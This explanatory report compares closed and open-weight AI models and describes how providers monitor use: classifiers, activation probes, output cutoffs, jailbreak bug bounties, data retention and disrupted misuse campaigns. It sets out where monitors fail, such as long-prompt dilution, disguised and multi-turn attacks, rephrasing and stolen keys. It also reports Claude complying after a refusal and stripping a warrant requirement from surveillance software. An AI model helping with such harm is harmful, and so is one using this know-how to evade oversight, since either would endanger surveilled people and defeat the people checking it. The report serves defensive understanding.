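# Closed and Open-Weight Frontier AI Models: Server-Side Monitoring versus Public Inspection

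## What are closed and open-weight models, and who controls what in each?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. Nearly everything it can do depends on its weights, a very long list of numbers that training adjusts until the output is useful. The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private and lets people use the model only through an app or an online service. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights online for anyone to download.

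Whether a model is closed or open-weight affects who can oversee it. The company that runs a closed model handles every request, so it can monitor for misuse, and users cannot turn the monitoring off. Outsiders can study the internals of an open-weight model, but they can also run it without any monitoring. Governments have begun to take positions on the choice. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, by the analyst firm RedMonk, recounts that in July 2026 White House officials floated a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models, which included most of the strongest open-weight models.

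At the start of December 2026, the leading closed models were Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic, GPT-6.2 Astra from OpenAI and Gemini 4 from Google. The leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the leading American one was Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1. On December 3, the AI researcher Raschka (2026) estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi was about three months behind the best public closed model and Ergo about six.

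### One request by two routes

On October 23, 2026, the programmer Simon Willison asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) shows the whole command, which contains the web address of a Moonshot server, a key that identifies the customer's account, the name of the model, the request and a setting for how long the model should work on it. The address belongs to Moonshot's application programming interface (API), which lets a user's software send requests to a model on Moonshot's servers.

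The next steps are much the same at any provider. The request travels over the internet in encrypted form, and the server decrypts it because the model needs the actual text. The server checks the API key and charges the account, in this case $2 per million tokens sent and $10 per million tokens returned. A token is a fragment of text about as long as a short word. Software then splits the request into tokens, converts them to numbers and combines those numbers with the weights through many multiplications. The result is a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete, and the server sends the answer back. All of this computation happens on the server, and the weights are never sent to the user's computer.

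So the request and the answer both pass, in readable form, through machines that Moonshot controls. Moonshot can store them, scan them or decline to answer. In October, people outside the company had no other way to use the model, although Moonshot had promised on its Kimi site to release the weights by November 4. It published them on time on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for download. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release the next day.

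Since then, anyone with enough hardware has also been able to run the same request themselves by downloading the weights and loading them into memory with free serving software. The most popular programs are vLLM and SGLang, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). The software sets up an API address on the user's own network, and Willison's command would need little change beyond replacing Moonshot's address with that one. The model performs the same multiplications, but Moonshot receives no text or account name and has nobody to bill. The model would also keep working without an internet connection.

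Running the largest open-weight models takes expensive hardware. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimated the hardware needed in early 2025 to run Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. Stored at one byte per weight, the model needed at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $200,000, not counting servers or electricity. At its original precision and with the longest inputs it accepts, it needed twelve. Kimi K3, which Moonshot trained further to make K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would fill 35 H100s and leave no room for the calculation itself, and RedMonk calls running K3 locally impractical. Much smaller open models can run on a personal computer, but they are less capable.

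People who want to use a large open model without buying the hardware can rent machines from a cloud company and run their own copy there. Solaiman and colleagues count this as self-hosting, along with running the model on one's own hardware. The user still decides what to run and what to record, though the cloud company can close the account. The easier option is to use a host, a company that runs the model on its own machines and sells access, whether or not it built the model. The user reaches the model through the host's API, so the text again passes through another company's servers.

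Much open-weight use goes through hosts. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that eight of the ten models with the most traffic in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts, have open weights. The hosts' share of all open-weight use is unknown because nobody counts what people run on private machines. Cost seems to push developers toward hosts. In a survey of 1,411 developers that Mozilla reports, the expense of infrastructure was the most common difficulty, at 27%.

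### The range of release

Developers have more than two options. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, arrange them on a scale from fully closed to fully open. With two common intermediate arrangements added, resale and gated download, the scale runs roughly as follows:

- The developer keeps the model for internal use. Google did this with Flamingo, an early model for images and text. Outsiders can rarely tell how far a company's private models are ahead of its public ones.
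- The developer offers the model through an app or an API, as Anthropic does with Claude.
- The developer also allows fine-tuning through the API. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. The customer supplies the examples, the provider does the training, and the weights stay where they were. OpenAI offered this for GPT-5.
- A cloud company resells access under a contract with the developer, so a second company handles requests.
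- The developer lets people download the weights once they have registered, accepted a licence or passed some check. This gate works only while every recipient keeps the files private.
- The developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, as DeepSeek did with its R1 model.
- The developer publishes the weights, the training data and the training code, and sets no limits on their use.

Only the last of these is open source in the full sense, although people often use the term for any downloadable model. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition, also asks for a description of the training data, and Mozilla found that none of sixteen notable open releases included one. A public consortium in Switzerland did release weights, data and code together.

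A free download may also come with conditions. Alibaba released a small version of its Qwen 3.8-Max model under a standard open-source licence, but the licence for the full-size version restricts commercial use. Such terms give the developer grounds to sue violators but no way to see who they are. RedMonk also points out that the law has not settled whether copyright covers weights.

A provider that keeps its weights private can offer the same model to different customers on different terms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and is available to everyone. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic could not maintain that distinction if it published the weights, because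 anyone could then run the model without the safeguards Anthropic places around it.

### Publication cannot be undone

A developer can open a closed model at any time by publishing its weights. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, partly because it feared spam and offensive output, and published the weights nine months later. Kimi K3.1 Pro was closed for twelve days before its developer published the weights. According to RedMonk, Chinese developers typically publish a model ten to fourteen days after announcing it, while American developers often take a hundred days or more, if they publish at all. RedMonk thinks developers now delay more often for commercial reasons than for safety reviews.

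A developer cannot take back an open-weight release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls such releases "one-directional". A company can change its policy only for models it has not yet published. Meta, which had published the Llama models, kept their successor, Muse Spark, closed in the spring of 2026, though by December an open-weight "Muse Spark Open" appeared in the benchmark tables that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo. Every copy of Llama that people had already downloaded kept working throughout.

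Hugging Face and similar sites can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier for casual users. More determined users can look for a copy saved or posted elsewhere. Existing copies also make flaws harder to fix. A closed provider that finds a flaw can fix the model for all its users at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and the flaw may remain in derivatives, the modified copies that other people have released.

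Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should be more cautious about a model's dangerous abilities when they plan to publish its weights, since they can do little to limit the damage afterwards. But delaying publication deprives researchers and smaller companies of a model they would have used in the meantime. A closed model may also not stay closed, since a thief who copied the weights could publish them. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025.

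### Who holds which power

Five powers matter most for oversight, and who holds each one depends on both how the developer released the model and who runs it.

| Power | Closed model | Open weights, run by a host | Open weights, run privately |
|---|---|---|---|
| See how people use it | The provider | The host | Only whoever runs it |
| Refuse a user | The provider | The host, but the user can go elsewhere | Nobody outside |
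| Change the model | The provider; customers only as far as it allows | The host, for its own service; anyone, for their own copy | Whoever runs it |
| Inspect its internals | The provider and those it admits | Anyone who downloads the weights | Anyone who downloads the weights |
| Withdraw it | The provider, for everyone | The host, from its own service only | Nobody, beyond deleting their own copy |

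A company that hosts an open-weight model (the middle column) is in the same technical position as a closed provider because requests arrive on its machines, where it can log them, filter them and close accounts. But other companies can offer the same model, so a customer whom one host turns away can try another or download the weights. The developer sees only the traffic on its own service, if it runs one. Debates about open weights often leave out hosted models and compare a fully supervised model with a fully unsupervised one. Solaiman and colleagues describe models on local hardware as hard or impossible to monitor, but that description doesn't apply to models that people reach through a host.

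The provider of a closed model sees less than the first column might suggest. When another business builds an app on the API, the provider receives the app's requests but may know nothing about the person typing. Tse and colleagues credit closed providers with real control over deployment but describe the providers' view of what customers do with a model as narrow.

Anyone can inspect a model's published weights, but customers who use the model through a host cannot tell from those weights whether the host is running a compressed or altered version. Running a private copy avoids this problem. A private copy also stays the same until its owner changes it, whereas a closed provider can replace a model that thousands of businesses rely on.

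Kimi K3.1 Pro was a closed model until November 4, when Moonshot released its weights. Little has changed for customers who still use Moonshot's API, since Moonshot handles their requests as it did in October. But Moonshot can no longer keep anyone from using the model, because a customer it turns away can download the same weights from Hugging Face.

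## How does a closed provider monitor use, and why can users not turn it off?

The provider of a closed model can check a request at several points on its servers. Its software checks the account first, then the text, and then monitors the model's internal activity and its answer as the model writes it. Afterwards, the provider may store the exchange and analyze it together with many others, and its staff may intervene.

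Users cannot turn these checks off because they control only the text they send. A server-side monitor is a separate program from the model, so it still checks the model's output when someone persuades the model to ignore its own rules. The answer is also generated on the server, which can withhold it from the user. People sometimes word a request so that a monitor fails to recognise it, but the monitor keeps running and may catch the next attempt.

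The provider can switch monitors off or set them differently for different customers, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos. Users mostly have to trust what the provider says about which monitors are running.

### The account and the request

The provider first checks who is making the request. An API key or login links the request to an account and any earlier warnings. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) mentions defences that block fraudulent sign-ups, and the company offers Mythos 5.2 only to approved partners. Account checks can stop a known abuser before any software examines the text. But an account does not always identify one person. Everyone who uses a business's app may share one key, and a thief with a stolen key looks like the customer who owns it. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), some of the misuse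 the company saw in 2026 involved stolen customer credentials, which are hard to spot without monitoring traffic.

A classifier then reads the request. Many of these classifiers look for requests about weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to their 2025 models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic trained such a classifier. The team starts with a "constitution", a list in plain English of what the classifier should allow and block. For chemical weapons, the list allows explaining the properties of household chemicals and forbids help with acquiring restricted ones. A language model then writes many requests and answers for each entry, and other software translates them, rephrases them or disguises them with known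 tricks. The team adds harmless text so that the classifier does not learn to flag every mention of chemistry, then trains a language model to distinguish allowed text from forbidden text. When a new danger appears, the team can edit the list and generate new examples.

An input classifier can stop a request before the model has written anything. But it works only from the wording, which in cybersecurity often doesn't reveal intent, because a network's defender and its attacker may ask the same question. So providers have milder responses than refusal. When a classifier flags a possible request for spam or malware, Anthropic can steer the answer by adding instructions to the system prompt, the text that a provider places ahead of the user's message. For Fable 5, released in June 2026, the company could send flagged requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos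 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, a consultancy's advice to businesses, cites Anthropic's figure that this happened in under 5% of sessions. An innocent user loses less from a weaker answer than from a refusal, so a provider that reroutes requests can flag more of them.

### Probes on the model's internal activity

As a model processes each token, every layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, its activations, and passes them to the next layer. These numbers carry the model's working interpretation of the text so far. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise harmful content in them. The simplest kind, a linear probe, gives each token the score

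score = σ(w · x + b)

where x is the list of activations, w is an equally long list of weights learned from labelled examples, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the score passes a threshold, the provider's software can intervene.

Probes add little computation because they use activations the model has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's successor to the 2025 work, gives an example based on Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 27B. A linear probe that reads all the model's layers needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate monitoring model with 4 billion weights, small by current standards, needs about 8 billion operations per token, about 20,000 times as many.

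Training a probe to judge an unfinished answer is difficult because the training labels apply to whole exchanges, and the opening of a harmful exchange is often harmless. If training penalised the probe for every low score in a harmful exchange, the probe would learn to flag harmless openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give the most weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful. They also average the scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd token does not trigger a flag. The resulting probe missed roughly 1.4% of attacks in a test on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to extract weapons information. That almost matched a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, although the probe flagged more harmless science questions.

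Long prompts caused another problem when Google DeepMind prepared probes for its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, including requests buried in prompts of 900,000 tokens or more. The basic linear probe missed 99% of the harmful requests in prompts that long, because it averages its score over the whole prompt and one harmful sentence among so much ordinary code barely changes the average. The team's preferred design, which averages over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest result, missed only 3%.

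That probe did much worse on other tests. It missed 9% of short attacks, 26% of attacks that developed over several messages and 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories. It also raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary short requests and 7% of harmless questions about security. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a monitor, cost more than 10,000 times as much. It missed fewer of the gradual and disguised attacks (14% and 21%) but wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless security questions. In the cheapest good arrangement, the probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones to Flash. This made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error overlapped. Google has since put probes informed by this work into live versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues studied only requests, not answers, and they say their techniques do little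 against attackers who adapt to the monitor.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer probe that also covers the model's answers and actions, built at Reflection AI for its own Beam model. The probe keeps a running summary of the conversation rather than scoring each token separately, so an earlier message can affect the score of a later one. When set to flag at most 5% of a deliberately difficult set of harmless sessions, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that used the large Kimi K3 model to read the text. Running the probe on an extra chip reduced the server's output by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users. A language model labeled which passages were harmful, so the 93.1% measures agreement with that model's labels.

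The server also needs a way to act on a probe's score. *Undercurrent* (2026), a design for running probes on live traffic, allows inline and asynchronous probes. An inline probe runs as part of producing each token and can abort the request before the next one. An asynchronous probe runs alongside generation and reports later. If it falls behind, it loses some data instead of slowing the answer.

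A probe reads the model's activations, while a monitor outside the model can read only the text. A probe may therefore detect a meaning that the wording hides, if the activations represent that meaning. API customers cannot build probes for a closed model because they don't receive its activations. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can build probes for it, and Alfano and colleagues built theirs to work with vLLM and SGLang.

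### The answer as the model writes it

A monitor on the output can detect whether the model actually gave dangerous help. The model may have declined a dangerous request, or given a dangerous answer to a request that looked innocent. Users expect to see an answer appear word by word, so Sharma and colleagues trained their output classifier to produce a new score after every token. When the score passes the threshold, the server stops sending the answer, and the user has only the part that has already arrived.

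This protection depends on the server cutting off the answer promptly. In an early test, a software error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Because of this error, one participant briefly appeared to have beaten the whole system.

That test was a bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws. Anthropic invited 405 people through the security company HackerOne to look for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that would make a guarded Claude model answer nearly any forbidden question, and offered up to $15,000. The contestants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten questions about weapons. Nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give, though some did extract harmful information. But the prototype refused far too many ordinary requests.

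A second version of the classifiers was more practical. In automated tests using unfamiliar attacks meant to elicit help with chemical weapons, the model refused over 95% of attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. The classifiers made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of requests on the Claude website and app, and increased the computation needed to run it by 23.7%.

Cunningham and colleagues then looked for weaknesses in this design. The output classifier read each answer on its own, and some harmful answers look innocent without the question. The team replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run, so they spent the rest of the project reducing that cost.

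In the final system, a probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% to an exchange classifier. The system then combines their scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45, and refuses if the result is too high. The team ran it silently alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 to record what it would have refused. Contestants also attacked it for an estimated 1,736 hours.

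| System | Serious flaws found per 1,000 attempts | Live requests refused | Added computing, with the older system as 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier alone | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The large saving is in computing. The 3.5 in the table is a percentage of the computing that the older classifiers added, not of the computing needed to run Claude. If those classifiers still added about 24% to the computing needed to run Claude, the new system adds a little under 1%.

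The gains on the other measures are less certain. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the previous paper's 0.38%, but when they measured the older design themselves, its rate was only 0.073%. Both intermediate systems refused less often than the final one. The final system's rate of serious flaws is based on one flaw in about 198,000 attempts, and a second would have raised it above the rates of the two systems before it. No contestant found a universal jailbreak for the final version.

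### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. That makes 95 correct flags and about 10,000 wrong ones, so fewer than 1 flag in 100 is correct.

In general, if p is the share of requests that are harmful, r the share of those that the monitor catches and f the share of harmless requests that it flags by mistake, then

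share of flags that are right = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Here p is 0.00001, a hundred times smaller than f, so nearly all flags are mistakes. Catching every harmful request would hardly help, because it would add only five correct flags to a total of more than 10,000.

A second check on the flagged requests helps much more. Suppose it keeps 90% of the correct flags and 1% of the wrong ones.

| Stage | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Share that are harmful |
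|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the first monitor | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Still flagged after the second check | about 86 | about 100 | 46% |

Staff would review fewer than 200 cases instead of 10,000, and nearly half of those would be harmful. But the provider would miss about 14 harmful requests instead of 5.

The example assumes that the second check makes different mistakes from the first. If both wrongly flag the same harmless chemistry questions, far more than 1% of the wrong flags will remain after the second check. This is a reason to combine a probe with a classifier that reads text. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores agreed less closely with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other, and that the probe and classifier together did better than either alone.

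The same arithmetic applies to real systems. A refusal rate of 0.05% means 5,000 refusals in 10 million requests, and if only 100 requests were harmful, at least 4,900 of those refusals would be mistakes. Google's preferred probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary requests, which would come to about 70,000. Kramár and colleagues therefore set their thresholds by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. A provider needs much better evidence to close an account than to refuse a request, because a user can often get past a wrong refusal by rephrasing, while a wrong ban may cut off a business.

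Repeated flags can supply some of that evidence. If false alarms occurred at random, at the rate in the example, a harmless user who sent 100 requests would have less than a one in 6,000 chance of triggering three or more. In practice they aren't random, and a toxicologist may trigger the same one every working day.

### Patterns across many conversations

The checks described so far mostly judge a single exchange or session. A person planning a cyberattack can split the work into small tasks, none alarming by itself, and spread them over several sessions or accounts. To detect this, a provider has to keep records and compare them across those sessions and accounts.

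Anthropic's main tool for seeing how people use Claude is Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations". It groups conversations into broad topics, so that staff can study usage without reading individual chats. These topics can reveal uses that nobody thought to look for, including harms that no classifier has been trained to find. Anthropic also uses the results to decide where it needs new safeguards, for example after research on how conversations with Claude affect people's emotions. But grouping is a poor way to catch a careful person misusing Claude, because their few conversations may be grouped into a large, harmless topic.

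Anthropic uses hierarchical summarisation to detect misuse that becomes apparent only across many interactions. A model first summarises each interaction, and a further step analyses the summaries for each account. For example, hundreds of requests from one account for political comments in the voices of different people may amount to an influence campaign, even though a single request would be unremarkable. The company applies this method to possible cyberattacks and to Claude's ability to operate a computer.

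A threat intelligence team investigates the most serious cases. It compares an account's activity with typical use, watches for sudden spikes, and follows hacker forums and reports from other companies. The team can therefore connect an account to events outside the provider's servers, which a classifier on a single request could not do.

This review happens after the model has answered, so it cannot undo help that Claude has already given to an attacker. It can stop the account from getting more help and give the company examples for training its faster monitors.

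### Staff, bans and reports

Automated systems can refuse a request on their own, but people make some decisions. An investigator can ask a customer whether it hired someone to test its security, or recognise that a suspicious series of questions comes from a university course. Anthropic said in its September 2026 announcement that people are still useful for confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms, even as automated review improves. The company may warn the account holder or, in severe cases, close the account. According to Forrester, Anthropic logs each time an employee views the data it keeps from Fable 5.

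Stricter rules apply to images of child sexual abuse. Anthropic compares the digital fingerprints of images uploaded to its own products with databases of known material. The law requires providers to report apparent cases to the authorities. OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible abuse material so its staff can review and report them, even if it has otherwise agreed to keep none of the customer's data.

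### What providers keep, and who gets an exception

Live checks on a request don't need stored data, but later review does. For years, some business customers have had zero data retention contracts, under which the provider does not store their requests or the model's answers. These contracts do not turn off live monitoring. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's existing safety systems still check each of these customers' interactions, but only one at a time. Anthropic keeps its safety classifiers' results even when it does not keep the text, so it could notice that an account had been flagged many times, but its staff could not read the flagged text.

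Anthropic stopped routinely offering these terms for its strongest models in June 2026. The company's *Covered Models* sets out the rules that applied in late November to Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 and their predecessors since Fable 5. Under these rules, Anthropic keeps requests and answers for at least 30 days and then deletes them automatically, unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them longer. Other Claude models stay on their existing terms. The change did not affect people with personal subscriptions, whose conversations Anthropic already kept.

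Banks, hospitals and law firms objected because many of them work under rules about who may see their data. Anthropic responded with a temporary exception and a longer-term alternative. Under the exception, eligible organisations can use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal work. The live classifiers and the usage policy still apply, and Anthropic can withdraw the exception.

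*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported on November 25 that the alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, had entered public beta. The customer stores the records in its own cloud account and encrypts them with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems search a moving window of recent records for signs of serious misuse. When they find something, they create a case file, without the requests or answers, for the customer's security team. Nobody at Anthropic or the cloud company can read the conversations.

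This moves human review from the provider to the customer. It suits a bank that wants to know whether a thief is using its key or whether an AI agent has gone beyond its instructions. It looks weaker when the customer is misusing the model, since the people who receive the warning may be the ones responsible. Anthropic would then depend mainly on the live classifiers, whose results it does see.

OpenAI previewed a similar but slightly different system, Private Safety Processing, in August. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the system would look for patterns across related interactions and send OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal without the text behind it. The records could stay on the customer's own infrastructure, or OpenAI could store them encrypted with keys the customer holds. OpenAI planned to begin introducing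 it in September.

Buying a model through a cloud company does not avoid monitoring either. Anthropic's 30-day rule covers Claude models sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as through its own service. When customers use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards through Amazon Bedrock or a deployment managed by Google, the cloud company, rather than Anthropic, operates the safeguards and keeps all the data inside its own systems. Pogorelec adds that Microsoft's version was still to come.

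Fine-tuning services also complicate monitoring. The provider can screen the customer's training examples, and its classifiers on the request and the answer work as before. But the training may weaken the model's tendency to refuse, which Tse and colleagues point out can happen even with common, harmless data. Fine-tuning also changes the activations that probes measure, so a provider that relies on probes would need to test them again on each customer's version of the model.

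## What has server-side monitoring caught, and what has it missed?

Monitoring by closed providers has exposed spies, thieves, propagandists and weapons engineers, in some cases before they did much harm, but in others long after. The most detailed public account, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and distillation. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, and Anthropic objects when other companies do this to Claude covertly and on a large scale.

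Anthropic picked these cases as the most notable and novel it found, so they are a poor guide to everyday misuse. Only one, a distillation case, involved the Fable or Mythos models. The rest involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Stronger safeguards may partly explain this, but Fable had also been available only since June.

### Two hacking cases

Anthropic tracks one espionage operation under the label GTG-20006, and its findings fit public reports that link the operation to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. Its targets included more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, among them ministries, embassies and military drone companies. The operators used AI to find targets, break into email accounts and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When a security product detected their malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer detected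 it.

Before Anthropic stopped the group, it had copied email from at least eight organisations, stolen the complete development kit for a drone's vision system and taken more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. Anthropic does not say when the group began using Claude, how the company detected it or how long the investigation took, so outsiders can't judge how quickly the company acted.

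The other case concerns several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it unless they pay. One affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. Anthropic eventually banned the affiliates' accounts and worked with victims and governments to limit the damage. By then the thieves had taken more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and had reached airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. One breach of a software company went from first access to bulk theft within hours, so a review of stored conversations the next day would have come too late to prevent it.

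The affiliates also stole API keys for AI services from their victims. One attacker used such a key for about three weeks, and in that time broke into a French retail chain and probed other organisations. In a separate case, a French-speaking activist used only stolen keys to run a month-long campaign against European political parties and media, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets.

### How far the operations got

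Anthropic uses the word "disrupted" for all its cases, but the operations were at very different stages when it stepped in.

| Operation | What first exposed it, where Anthropic says | How far it had got |
|---|---|---|
| Platform for profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf | Not stated | A pilot, with no sign of later stages in use against real targets |
| About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | Anthropic's own investigations | At least 8,913 articles, most with little real readership |
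| Russian propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic | A tip from outside investigators | Daily FM broadcasts, which local news outlets repeated |
| Guidance software for rockets and missiles in northern Yemen | Anthropic's own investigations | One test-firing, which apparently failed |
| Dating apps with AI personas that posed as people | Not stated | Conversations with at least 25,000 people in two weeks |
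| Phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service | Not stated | In operation, and still running after the ban |

A provider has a good chance to act early against influence campaigns, because the operators plan and write their material on its servers before posting it. Once the material is posted, Anthropic can no longer follow it and depends on social media companies and researchers. Two of the nine influence cases in the report began with outside tips. One was the radio operation, which the project All Eyes on Wagner had been investigating. The other was a batch of fake grassroots posts in Kenya, which Anthropic found after OpenAI warned it about people who had returned to OpenAI's platform after a ban.

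Finished software is much harder to take back. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to write a surveillance system that covers all three national mobile operators and roughly 25 million SIM cards. At the consultant's request, Claude removed a warrant requirement from the part that compiles a dossier on any phone number. The system runs on local models in Mali, so banning the consultant from Claude left the surveillance in place. The Yemeni group, too, had already built a simulation toolkit that works offline.

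### Bans that did not hold, and requests that got through

People whose accounts are banned can open new ones. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application that proposed altering the chikungunya virus in ways that could make it spread more easily or escape immunity. Staff still investigated because a military institute was to do the work. They traced the requests to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts and told other laboratories and government authorities. The platform's operator returned within days, then began using more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. The platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention.

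In a second biology case, a researcher working on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Classifiers kept the researcher from using Anthropic's stronger models for this work, and the company estimates that its weaker models gave limited, mostly clerical help. Two other projects, on venoms and toxins, went ahead with little interference. This was deliberate, because the classifier is meant to stop novices from making known weapons of mass harm, and research on new toxins can also lead to painkillers.

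Anthropic concludes that classifiers alone cannot handle this kind of science and that providers also need vetted access and stored data. The cases support that view, but Anthropic chose which ones to publish, and they help it defend its unpopular 30-day retention rule.

The company also admits uneven results in other cases. In one operation by Chinese security agencies, Claude refused a request, then complied when the user asked again. In another, it helped through many sessions and nothing stopped it. The dating apps were harder still to detect, because each exchange looked like ordinary role-play and the fraud was visible only when looking at the whole business.

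Distillation produced by far the largest numbers. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, peaking at nearly 3 million a day. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another. Anthropic also found that Moonshot had secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. Monitoring at this scale could identify the companies responsible, but much of the copying had already happened by then.

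### What OpenAI and Google report

OpenAI publishes shorter reports, each on one or a few operations. In October 2026 it released *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, which covers one Russian and one Iranian campaign. As Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the Russian operators appeared to control a fake research centre in Latin America whose local employees did not know whom they worked for. The operators also forged leaked documents, and some of their false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026.

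OpenAI and Anthropic both rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six according to how far the material spreads. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI rated the Russian campaign Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level. Bot Mutiny adds that the Russians mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior rather than the propaganda itself, so OpenAI could learn about activities in which its model had played little part.

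Most of the other campaigns reached few people. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of accounts, probably from China. One blamed data centres for higher electricity prices, and the other attacked American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI found no meaningful spread beyond the operators' own activity. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described how an inquiry into AI-written social media posts led staff to a supposed think tank in Israel. The think tank had copied academic work on its website and an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. This campaign also seems to have had a small audience. The same month, TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned the accounts of a scam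 operation in Cambodia and blocked new registrations.

Google's threat intelligence group also studies many hackers who don't use Google's models. Its February 2026 report on AI misuse gave particular attention to distillation, including one campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract Gemini's reasoning.

Anthropic's September report discloses more about failures than the others. It describes refusals that users overcame and a banned operator who came back. For many cases, it also lists technical traces, such as web domains, that other companies can search for. OpenAI's June report explains how the operators worked and how little they achieved, but doesn't give the number of accounts. Neither report describes false alarms that investigators discarded or innocent customers who lost access.

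### What the counts can tell

Providers publish some totals. In October 2025, OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks since February 2024, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reported that OpenAI had tied more than 15,000 accounts to a single attempt to distil its model.

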